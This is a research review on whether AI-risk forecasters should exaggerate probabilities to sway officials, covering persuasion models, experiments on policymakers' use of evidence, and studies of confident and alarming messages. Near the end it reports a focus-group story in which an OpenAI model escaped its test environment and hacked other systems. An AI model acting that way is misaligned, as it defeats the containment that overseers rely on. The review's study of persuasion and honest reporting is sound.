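*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which miscalibrated advice offset a human error. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type associated with cancer. They practised first with the correct answers and then with predictions from an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0 or 100%, and a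 third saw only yes-or-no classifications. In a final test without the AI, only the group that had seen the over-cautious probabilities was better calibrated than before. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. The novices had started out far too certain, and this group learned from the display to be less certain. It did not improve more than the other groups at telling the cells apart.

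This is only weak support for slanting policy advice. The experiment measured what people had learned once the advice was gone, and the distortion that helped them was understating confidence. The paper also cites earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions with an AI's help when its stated confidence was more extreme, so a distortion that helps in one task can hurt in another. It adds that the results don't justify covert misreporting. The calibrated probability should stay available, and the purpose of any adjusted version should be explicit.

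### When officials expect a slant

The main reply to the case for slanting is that officials will expect it. The official in the earlier example acts at 25%, while society would want him to act at 10%. Suppose each danger's true probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30%. If the forecaster always reports honestly, he acts one time in six, when the figure is above 25%, and society gains an average of 2.9 per danger compared with doing nothing. If she reports 30% whenever the true probability is above 10%, and he believes her, he acts two times in three and the average gain rises to 6.7.

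But suppose he understands what she is doing. He can now infer from a report of 30% only that the true risk is between 10% and 30%, or 20% on average. That is below his threshold, so he does nothing and society gains nothing. This happens even when the risk really is 28%, though he would have acted on an honest report of that figure. With these numbers, slanting is better than honesty only if she has more than a 44% chance of keeping him fooled.

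The policymaker's suspicion would matter less if the risks varied more. If they were spread evenly up to 50%, the average risk when the forecaster gave a warning would be 30%, and he would act on the warning even though he knew she exaggerated.

Economists call advice of this kind cheap talk, because it takes no effort or expense to give and the listener can't verify it. In the classic analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that an adviser whose interests differ from the listener's can reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* and confirmed the theorem.

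In the standard example, an official chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 100 and wants it to match the probability of harm, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The forecaster always wants a higher level. If she wants 5 points more, she can convey only whether the probability is below 13%, between 13% and 47%, or above 47%. If she wants 10 points more, she can convey only whether it is above or below 30%. If she wants 25 points more, she can convey nothing.

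The policymaker can't trust exact numbers, because the forecaster would add 5 points to each, he would subtract 5, and she would then have to add 10. He can trust broad ranges, because reporting the next range up would push his response well past what she wants. The higher ranges are wider because a biased forecaster would claim high risk anyway. Since he corrects for her bias, it gains her nothing on average, and both lose the detail that exact numbers would have given.

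Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, apply the theory to shared dangers such as climate change. Their expert counts the harm to everyone, but each person the expert advises counts only the harm to themselves. The official who bears 40 of the 100 is a small example of this problem. Because listeners expect the expert to exaggerate, communication fails when there are many contributors, when each suffers little from the damage, and when uncertainty about the damage is limited.

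Colo and Pommey believe that climate experts tell the truth, and that people ignore them anyway because the experts would have a motive to mislead them. If that's right, a forecaster can't become credible just by being honest, because officials also need a way to check that she is.

### Reputation

In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), a listener who is unsure of an adviser's motives learns about them from her track record. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. This gives even an adviser with bad motives a reason to tell the truth for a while, but at some point she may gain more by using her reputation to get a lie believed.

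A forecaster has most reason to exploit her reputation for accuracy when the current decision matters more to her than all the later ones. A warning about an AI catastrophe could easily be such a case. She might predict benchmark scores accurately for years and then exaggerate the one probability she cares most about. An official who understands this will give her record less weight when the stakes are highest. Her record on benchmarks is also weak evidence of her honesty about catastrophe, where too few forecasts have resolved for anyone to check.

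Reputation can also distort forecasts downwards. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) considers an honest adviser whose listener suspects she may be biased. Suppose an official thinks a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and his adviser's information is right 90% of the time. If he is sure she is honest, a warning raises his estimate from 50% to 90%. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that she is an alarmist who would warn him regardless, the same warning raises it only to 63%. Reassurance still lowers his estimate to 10%, because an alarmist would never reassure him.

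In this model, warnings lower an adviser's reputation even when they turn out to be correct, so an honest adviser who wants officials to listen to her next year has a reason to play down a danger now. If she cares enough about her future influence, her advice carries no information. A forecaster who lowers her estimate to avoid sounding like a doomsayer is also slanting it, though others may mistake this for caution.

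Repeated dealings also fail to keep an adviser honest when the official can't replace her. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies a listener who depends on a single expert. He could threaten to ignore her for good if she lies, but he needs her information, so after a lie both of them would rather start afresh. Because she expects this, the threat deters her much less. The paper proves that such a listener always falls short of the best result that repeated advice could otherwise give him. An official who can consult several independent forecasters is in a stronger position.

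### Persuasion without a false statement

Forecasters can also influence officials without saying anything untrue. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30%. The prosecutor instead designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones, and he truthfully reports every result. Half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them, 60% of the total, even though she knows how he designed the investigation.

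The same method works on the official with a 10% threshold. He counts restricting a model as a loss of 10 and leaving a dangerous one unrestricted as a loss of 100. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 new AI models are dangerous. His starting estimate for any model is then 5%, so without further information he restricts none. A forecaster who wants more restrictions designs a test that fails all 50 dangerous models and 450 of the 950 harmless ones, and she commits to publishing every result. One in ten of the 500 models that fail is dangerous, which just reaches the official's threshold, so he restricts all 500.

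He now acts half the time, even though he has heard no false statement, and he is no better off than if he had done nothing. The restrictions cost 5,000, the same as the 50 dangerous models would have cost him. A perfect test would have led him to restrict only those 50, at a cost of 500.

Half is also the most she can achieve by any means if he understands what she is doing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication, including lying, gets a persuader more from a listener who draws correct conclusions. A false number could do better only if he believed it, and selected evidence can also do better if he misunderstands it. If he thinks that only 5% of harmless models fail the test, he will take a failure to mean a 51% chance of danger, about five times the correct figure. A forecaster who selects and stresses true facts can therefore move a decision as far as one who invents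 a number.

The result depends on the forecaster being committed to publishing reassuring results as well as alarming ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this assumption is a reasonable approximation for registered clinical trials and for commissioned studies whose results are hard to suppress. In *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements*, Vosooghi and Caparrós apply a similar model to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. In their model, the panel's best policy is to reveal everything it knows above a certain threshold.

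### When slanting pays

Slanting a forecast is most likely to help when the forecaster gives advice only once, nobody can detect the bias, and her values are better than the official's. She also needs to know roughly how high a risk would prompt him to act, or she may exaggerate without changing his decision.

Officials seldom get advice only once. A forecaster may have a single meeting with an official before a vote, but he will hear from other forecasters on the next bill and judge them partly by her. If she exaggerates, much of the harm falls on her colleagues, so she has less reason to hold back than would be best for the field as a whole. The closest case to one-time advice is a decision so important that no later advice matters. Such decisions are possible with AI, but a forecaster who wants to exaggerate will find it easy to believe that she is facing one.

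Quite plausibly, nobody could detect the bias in a single number, since one outcome can't expose it. The forecaster's motive is much easier to see. In the cheap-talk models, the official never catches her in a lie and only has to notice that she wants him to act. Rival forecasters, and companies that would bear the cost of the restrictions, also have good reason to look for signs of exaggeration.

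In some cases, the forecaster's values may well be better than the officials'. Officials face elections, and much of the harm from an AI disaster could fall on foreigners or future generations, who can't vote in them. But forecasters also have interests that differ from society's. If protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, society should act only when the risk is above 10%. A forecaster who counts only half the cost will want action at 5%. If she persuades officials to act by exaggerating a 7% risk, society pays 10 to avoid an expected loss of 7.

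When the disagreement really is about values, she can also state it openly by reporting 15% and pointing out that the official is counting only 40 of the 100 in harm. He may not care, but the people who would bear the other 60 can use the honest figure to put pressure on him and to decide how much protection to buy for themselves.

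## What makes policymakers act on evidence?

The case for slanting a forecast depends on whether a higher number makes an official more likely to act. Economists and political scientists have tested a similar idea by giving officials research findings and recording what they did next. None of these experiments used a forecast of AI risk, and most involved cheap programmes that hardly anyone opposed. The experiments can still show how much the strength of the evidence matters compared with how well it fits an official's circumstances.

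### Telling officials about a finding

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors who gathered in Brasília in October and November 2016 to prepare for four-year terms starting in January. The researchers invited 881 of them at random to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. An instructor went through trials in which such letters had persuaded more people to pay, showed the mayors a sample letter and gave them a short written summary. Interviewers phoned the towns 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent reminders, without knowing which mayors had been invited.

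About 38% of the invited mayors attended. In the control group, 32% of towns used reminders, and attending raised the chance that a town used them by 10.3 percentage points. Across all invited towns, whether or not the mayor attended, the average increase was roughly 4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of attending runs from about zero to 21 points, so the trial is fairly good evidence that information can change policy, but poor evidence of how large the effect is.

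Some of the mayors acted on an honest summary, but the policy suited them unusually well. Reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and politically safe, and the mayors wanted more tax revenue. A municipal association they trusted had organised the convention, which was held just before they took office. Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation without the research would have worked equally well. Restrictions on AI have few of these advantages. They can be expensive, companies may fight them, and if they succeed, nobody sees the disaster they prevented.

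### How officials weigh an estimate

A second experiment by the same team looked at how 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 Brazilian municipalities changed their minds. Each estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and could then give up lottery tickets to learn the result of a real trial. The lottery prize was a trip to the United States, and on average the officials gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it, though about a quarter didn't change theirs at all.

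The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the extra weight was far too small. A Colombian trial had almost 11 times as many participants as a Jamaican one. Under simple assumptions, a perfect statistical learner would have given the Colombian trial almost 11 times as much weight, relative to the learner's prior beliefs, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times as much.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) asked 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices to assign probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, then showed them new results and asked them to do it again. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants changed their estimates more when the results were better than they had expected than when they were worse, and they paid too little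 attention to confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six typical studies of cash payments to families, someone with these biases would believe that the payments raise school enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, when a perfect learner would say 4.1. They would also be too sure of their estimate, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. Researchers showed these biases about as much as policymakers did.

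The findings are not entirely consistent. Hjort's team looked for the same bias towards good news and found no sign of it. Vivalt and Coville's evidence that people neglect confidence intervals is noisy, and their participants did respond to uncertainty when dividing a small fund of real money. Those who had seen wide intervals gave cash transfers a share 8.4 percentage points smaller. Participants also took more notice of sample sizes than of equivalent confidence intervals. If the same is true of forecasts, an official who hears "5%, but anywhere from 1% to 20%" may treat it much like a firm 5%, but may take the uncertainty more seriously if the forecaster explains its cause, such as how few past cases the estimate rests on.

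The strongest experimental support for exaggeration comes from *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026). In November 2025, 1,713 American local officials saw pairs of invented programmes, each described on 15 points such as cost, sample size and results, and chose which one in each pair they would recommend. The table shows how much some of these points changed the chance of a recommendation.

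| Change in the description | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 percentage points |
| Favourable politics instead of unfavourable | +8.9 |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | +5.4 |
| Statistically significant result instead of insignificant | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 (could be chance) |

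Effect size mattered to officials about as much when the evidence came from a focus group as when it came from a randomised experiment. Officials also rated programmes with large effects as better tested, even though nothing else about the programmes had changed. They were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect if the table gave that effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. A forecaster could use a similar contrast without saying anything false, since a risk that goes from 1% to 2% has risen by one percentage point and has also doubled.

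On this evidence, a forecaster who replaced 10% with 30% could expect more officials to back her proposal, and few to ask how she got the figure. But only 0.7% of the officials whom Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, few of them held elected office, and they were choosing between hypothetical programmes.

In other surveys, officials put more weight on where evidence comes from. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) asked 172 government and aid officials to choose between pairs of education programmes. In the final version, Vivalt and colleagues calculate that policymakers would accept a 5.0-point smaller effect on enrolment if a local expert recommended the programme. They would prefer a programme tested in another part of the world to one tested in their own country only if its effect was 5.8 points larger. Cash payments to families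 typically raise enrolment by about 5 points, so policymakers gave a local expert's recommendation about as much weight as the whole effect of a typical cash programme. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational research.

The best evidence that officials do notice the quality of evidence is an experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States, which its researchers describe in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*. Each official read either strong evidence (several large studies) or weak evidence (a single small study or an anecdote) about policies such as rent control and cash assistance. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. These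 results may differ from Spohn's because of how the evidence was presented. Spohn's participants had to notice the evaluation method among 15 entries in a table, whereas these officials read a message that contained little besides the evidence. Officials may care about the quality of evidence but overlook it unless someone points it out.

### What cities did with their own trials

Policymakers who recommend a programme in a survey don't have to find the staff, money and attention to carry it out. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helps governments apply psychology. Each trial tested a change to a letter, email or similar message, for example to get more people to pay their bills on time. The cities had helped design the messages, which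 cost little, and had approved them before testing them on their own residents. These conditions favoured adoption, so if good evidence can lead to action by itself, it should have done so in these cities.

By 2021 the cities had adopted 27% of the tested messages. They adopted 30% of the messages that clearly worked and 25% of those that had no effect or made things worse. The researchers and practitioners DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed had predicted a much larger gap, 47% against 11%.

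The strongest predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending some version of the message before the trial. When it had, it adopted the new wording 67% of the time (14 of 21 trials). When the trial had introduced a new message, the city kept it only 12% of the time (6 of 52) and otherwise stopped sending anything. The gap was just as large when the researchers compared messages within the same city, and it was similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that the main cause was organisational inertia. When a department already sends a letter every month, someone has the job of sending it and can easily change the words. After a trial of a new letter, nobody has that job. City employees who were asked what would have helped said that their leaders needed to make adoption a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence among the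 least useful options.

The strength of evidence may also have made a difference. Adoption rose from 17% for the third of messages with the smallest effects to 38% for the third with the largest, and with only 73 trials, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Still, this 21-point difference is much smaller than the 55-point gap between old and new messages. The Brazilian results may fit the same pattern. When DellaVigna's team reanalysed them, the information session seemed to have persuaded more of the towns that were already sending something to taxpayers, although the team says another model could also explain this.

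In Spohn's survey, effect size mattered more than anything else, but in the cities it mattered much less than existing routines. Perhaps big numbers impress officials, but officials usually can't act on them without a procedure that someone already runs. If so, a forecaster who triples her estimate may win more agreement in a meeting without prompting much more action. She would probably do better to supply an honest figure for a risk assessment that an agency already has to write every year.

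### Relevance, credibility and fairness

The best-known general account of why governments use some advice and ignore the rest comes from research on the environment. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003) argued that science is more likely to influence action when the people it is meant for see it as relevant, credible and legitimate. Advice is relevant if it answers a question they face, credible if they believe it is technically sound, and legitimate if they think the process that produced it was fair. A fair process is usually one that was open about its methods and took account of people with different interests and values.

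Relevance, fairness and technical strength can support one another. Someone who has helped to choose the question may find the answer both more relevant and fairer. But the three qualities also conflict. Suppose a government sets up a panel to estimate the risk from AI. If ministers choose the questions, the answers will be more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that ministers also influenced the estimates. If AI companies and their critics both get seats, more people will accept the process as fair, but scientists may dismiss the result as a negotiated number. If the panel consists only of scientists who work in private, it may look technically strong but answer questions no official has asked. Policymakers may not act on advice that falls too far short on any one of the three, even if it is strong on the others.

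Cash's group was writing about what users perceive, so accuracy matters in their framework only by affecting how credible users find the information. A famous forecaster with a poor record could therefore seem credible when an unknown one with an excellent record would not. The framework is more useful as a checklist than as a prediction because it is hard to refute. If officials ignore a piece of advice, someone can nearly always say afterwards that they found it irrelevant, doubtful or unfair.

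*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, describes an experiment that randomly divided 96 US congressional offices into two groups. In the first group, trained staff asked each office what it needed to know about children and families, then arranged meetings with researchers who could help. The second group received only links to public resources. Over the next six months, 23% more of the offices in the first group introduced bills that mentioned research. The two groups had not differed in the six months before.

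These offices also valued conceptual use of research 7% more than the others did, but they didn't value instrumental or symbolic use any more. That should reassure researchers who worry that politicians they work closely with will use their research only to argue for positions they already hold. The bills are weaker evidence than they may seem, however, because Crowley and colleagues counted bills that called for new studies as well as bills that relied on existing findings. They didn't test whether the research was sound or whether it improved the bills.

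The importance of timing is still uncertain. The Brazilian mayors heard about the letters just before taking office, and the congressional offices met researchers while they were working on the issue, so both trials had good timing. But neither compared good timing with bad, and the congressional programme combined good timing with personal contact and relevance. The evidence that fit and routine matter is stronger than the evidence for timing, even though officials often complain that research reaches them too late.

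### Forecasting platforms inside government

Governments have tried to make probability forecasts part of their routines. From 2010 to 2020, the US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market that was open only to staff with top-secret clearance, and thousands joined. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability.

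It is still unclear whether the market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. Stastny and Lehner compared the two in 2018. The reports were not written to answer the market's questions, so five analysts read them and judged what probabilities they implied. The market was more accurate than those probabilities. The following year the psychologist David Mandel reanalysed the results and found that the analysts' own forecasts had been about as accurate as the market's. The probabilities they attributed to the reports were also close to their own forecasts, which casts doubt on whether the study had measured the reports' accuracy at all.

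Accuracy doesn't seem to have decided the market's future. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed national security professionals about why the agencies had never regularly included such forecasts in their reports. The main obstacles they heard about were bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the platforms could do. As with a new letter in one of the city trials, nobody's existing work depended on the market.

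The British government opened its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Users gave probabilities for world events, and the site scored them. The Economist reported a year later that about 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. The government has since closed the platform. There seems to be no public evaluation of how accurate it was or which decisions it affected, and no public explanation of why it ended, so we can't learn much from it about whether such platforms work. It does show that many officials will make forecasts when given the chance, but not that ministers will use them.

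### Does forecasting deserve its funding?

In 2026 some forecasters began to argue in public about whether donors should keep funding forecasting. Much of the money has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they will do the most good. One critic, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, wanted the funding to stop. He estimated that the movement had spent close to $100 million on forecasting, and he thought that much money should have produced visible benefits by now. He could point to hens freed from cages and people saved by malaria nets, but he couldn't name an important decision that a forecast had clearly improved. He thought the funding continued mainly because forecasting had become part of the movement's culture, and added that forecasting was fun, which made it easy to mistake for productive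 work.

A former spending official at the British Treasury said that if an official puts a raw percentage into advice for a Secretary of State, the minister's private office or a senior colleague will probably send it back as too technical. Some of the ministers he worked with couldn't read a graph properly. Senior officials often didn't know which risks to look at, and wanted help finding the right question more than they wanted a probability. At the Harvard panel in June, as Harvard Kennedy School reported, the former homeland security official Juliette Kayyem said that officials spend most of their time on dangers that are both likely and serious. An AI catastrophe that forecasters consider unlikely would not be one of those dangers.

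The Treasury man still thought numbers were useful inside a department, because they reveal disagreements that words like "likely" conceal. If two people in a meeting find that their estimates differ by 40 percentage points, they can discuss why. He wanted donors to spend less on platforms and research and more on training officials. He had an interest in this, because he had failed to get funding for workshops that he said the civil service's policy training team and the Bank of England had wanted.

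He also said that decision-makers don't care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another. A grantmaker who is also a superforecaster knew of no important institution that would respond differently to forecasts of 63% and 65%. That is probably right for mid-range probabilities, but for rare disasters, forecasts of 1% and 3% may fall on opposite sides of an official's decision threshold.

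The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, told the critics that its work had influenced decisions about the policies leading AI companies use to manage the risks of more capable models, and had informed research at American and British government agencies. He said the institute had also advised senior US national security officials and was in contact with the Congressional Budget Office and Britain's science and technology department. He couldn't publish most of the details because the clients' work was confidential, but he had shown them to the institute's funders. He suggested comparing the institute with think tanks, whose influence is also hard to trace.

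The example he could describe most fully involved a foundation, Coefficient Giving. Participants in one of the institute's tournaments predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, but these scores turned out to have little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. He said this had partly inspired the foundation to offer grants for better tests, and the public call for proposals cites the tournament. He also pointed to citations in the International AI Safety Report and in major newspapers. However, he said forecasting had had far less impact than he had long hoped, and he was unsure whether its impact would be large enough in future.

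Another participant objected, more basically, that influence is only good if the forecasts are good. The median superforecaster in the same tournament gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The participant remembered the figure as 1%, thought even that was absurdly low, and suspected that the institute's advice had made company policies worse. The chief executive answered that superforecasters and specialists largely agreed on the biological and cyber risks, which the institute had mainly advised on. Their agreement makes the advice less eccentric, but both groups could still be wrong. The chief executive also said that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests.

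The public evidence shows that officials, companies and journalists pay attention to the institute's forecasts. Outsiders can partly trace one decision to them, made by a foundation that has also commissioned work from the institute, but no government decision. The forecasts may still have influenced governments privately, since national security agencies rarely explain their decisions and an official who has absorbed an idea may never cite it. But outsiders can't give much weight to successes they can't check, particularly when the person reporting them has an organisation to fund.

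The critics have not proved their case either. Most efforts to tailor forecasts to particular decisions are only a few years old, and the former Treasury official had no public evidence that training would improve policy. His account of the obstacles is the best-supported part of the dispute because it matches what the intelligence professionals said in interviews and what happened to the new letters in American cities.

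An economist who helps run a platform for predicting research results said in the discussion that she knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts change what organisations do, but was working on one. Such a trial could be modelled on the Brazilian and congressional experiments. An institute with more requests than it can handle could choose at random which policy teams to help first, and an outside reviewer bound by the same confidentiality could compare their decisions with those of the teams still waiting. The reviewer would also need to check later whether the forecasts had been right, because a trial that measured only uptake would count an influential but inaccurate forecast as a success.

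## Do confident or alarming forecasts persuade better, and what do failures cost?

A forecaster can exaggerate by sounding surer than she is or by making the danger sound greater. Psychologists have studied the first for decades, mostly with students. Experiments on alarming messages about AI are newer. Most of what researchers know about the harm done by failed warnings comes from studies of weather warnings.

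### When confidence works

In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers. Both advisers gave the chance that each of several stocks would rise, and both were right about the same number of stocks, but one was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). They thought he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence also led them to overestimate how often he had been right. Price and Stone call this tendency to infer knowledge from confidence the confidence heuristic.

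The heuristic doesn't always favour alarm. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe has a 5% chance could sound more confident by saying either that the chance is 95% or that it will never happen. A forecaster who moves from 5% to 30% to attract attention will sound more worried but less certain.

Confidence can also backfire when people learn of a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments with college students. In one, 103 participants read conflicting testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. They initially found the confident witness more credible, but favored the unsure one after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that credibility depended on whether witnesses had been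 justified in believing what they said. That should encourage a forecaster who says 20% and explains why, since the outcome can go against her forecast without her having claimed too much.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, investigated why the two lines of research disagreed. They asked people to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with prizes for accuracy. An adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture then gave a ten-pound range and said how sure he was, and participants could revise their guesses. Confident advisers said they were about 95% sure on average, and unsure ones about 30%. Half of each group were right about five photographs in a row, and half were wrong about all five.

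In the first study, 184 people saw the true weight after each of these guesses. They rated confident advisers slightly above unsure ones when the advice was right (4.0 against 3.7 out of 5), but well below them when the advice was wrong (2.2 against 2.8). How far people moved towards the advice depended on the adviser's accuracy, and confidence made no significant difference.

The second study varied whether its 377 participants could check the adviser's record. The table shows how far they moved towards the advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely.

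| Could people check the adviser's accuracy? | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, free of charge | 0.72 | 0.63 (could be chance) |
| Yes, for one lottery ticket per photograph | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| No | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When people couldn't check an adviser's accuracy, accurate advisers were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones. When checking required giving up a ticket, 53% of people with an unsure adviser checked at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confidence therefore persuaded people and also made them less likely to check for mistakes.

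Nobody can yet check a forecast of AI catastrophe against the outcome, so officials who hear one are in the same position as the people in the bottom row. Forecasts of benchmark scores or company revenue are closer to the top row, because the outcomes are known within months. A forecaster who makes both kinds risks her credibility if she overclaims about benchmarks or revenue, but these experiments give her little reason to expect punishment for overclaiming about catastrophe.

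Some listeners distrust confidence even before they see a mistake. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking tended to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed predictable, while people who scored badly took it as a sign of expertise. Forecasters also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if it was lower on average. Someone forecasting AI risk might therefore seem more expert if she gives 80% to one development and 3% to another, provided she believes those numbers.

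### Unsure people and uncertain forecasts

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested the confidence heuristic, which forecasters sometimes cite as a reason to leave out probabilities. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then judged the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a numerical probability or a range, or said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between advisers, they more often picked one who gave uncertain advice than one who claimed certainty. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes, as an exception, that people disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

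The studies can both be right because Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities with flat predictions, while Price and Stone compared two advisers who both gave probabilities, one more extreme than the other. Listeners may be happy to hear a probability and still be more impressed by 90% than by 70%. Forecasters therefore have no excuse for hiding uncertainty altogether, though they still have a temptation to understate it.

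It may also help to explain where the uncertainty comes from. In an experiment that Lohre (2020) presented as a conference poster, people thought a leader was much less competent when he or she admitted to being personally uncertain than when he or she described the situation as uncertain. An AI forecaster could say "nobody has measured this yet" instead of "I don't know", if that is true.

Numerical ranges also damage trust less than vague caveats do. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) showed 4,249 people short texts about subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Across four experiments, the range lowered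 trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people behind the figure, but the vague sentence lowered it by 0.21. The team then surveyed 1,531 readers of an unemployment article on the live BBC News website. Adding a range to the headline rate did not measurably reduce their trust in the number or in the statisticians.

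Unemployment figures describe the present, and people may judge forecasts differently. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested both forecasts and current estimates with 2,309 British adults during the first wave of COVID-19. One group read that deaths in the coming week would average about 591 a day, and another also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range again made no significant difference to trust, but a vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number.

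Earlier research on environmental health risks was less reassuring. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes a study in which about a third of people felt that discussing a range made the government seem less competent. Estimates of AI risk are also far less precise than the estimates in these experiments. Kerr's highest figure was three times the lowest, while respected forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI anywhere from well under 1% to more than 10%. Nobody has shown that people keep their trust when given a range that wide.

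### Fame and accuracy

Journalists decide which forecasters most officials hear about, and they too may prefer confident ones. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported on 284 political and economic experts who had made tens of thousands of forecasts since the 1980s. The experts the media sought most tended to be more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. His explanation was that experts who see the world through one big idea make bold, simple predictions, which suit television better than carefully weighed possibilities.

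Tetlock's finding is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that overclaiming makes experts famous. Fame might make them overconfident, or their style of thinking might cause both. Tetlock also measured media prominence rather than influence on decisions, and the officials who make those decisions may take advice from people who never appear on television. Still, an official who finds forecasters through the news will probably hear from ones who are more overconfident than most.

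### Do alarming messages about AI persuade?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits, or read nothing. The items about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe throughout.

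Alarm about extinction seems less effective at getting people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach's team wants to mobilise the public, and argues that anger about everyday harms will create demand for laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. The survey didn't test this, because it only ranked messages against one another and didn't record whether anyone later signed a petition or called a legislator. Legislators who hear mainly about chatbots and children may well pass a law that covers only those issues.

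A message can combine current problems with warnings of future catastrophe. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules worked with all of them. The story began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, and a favourable reaction in the room may not last.

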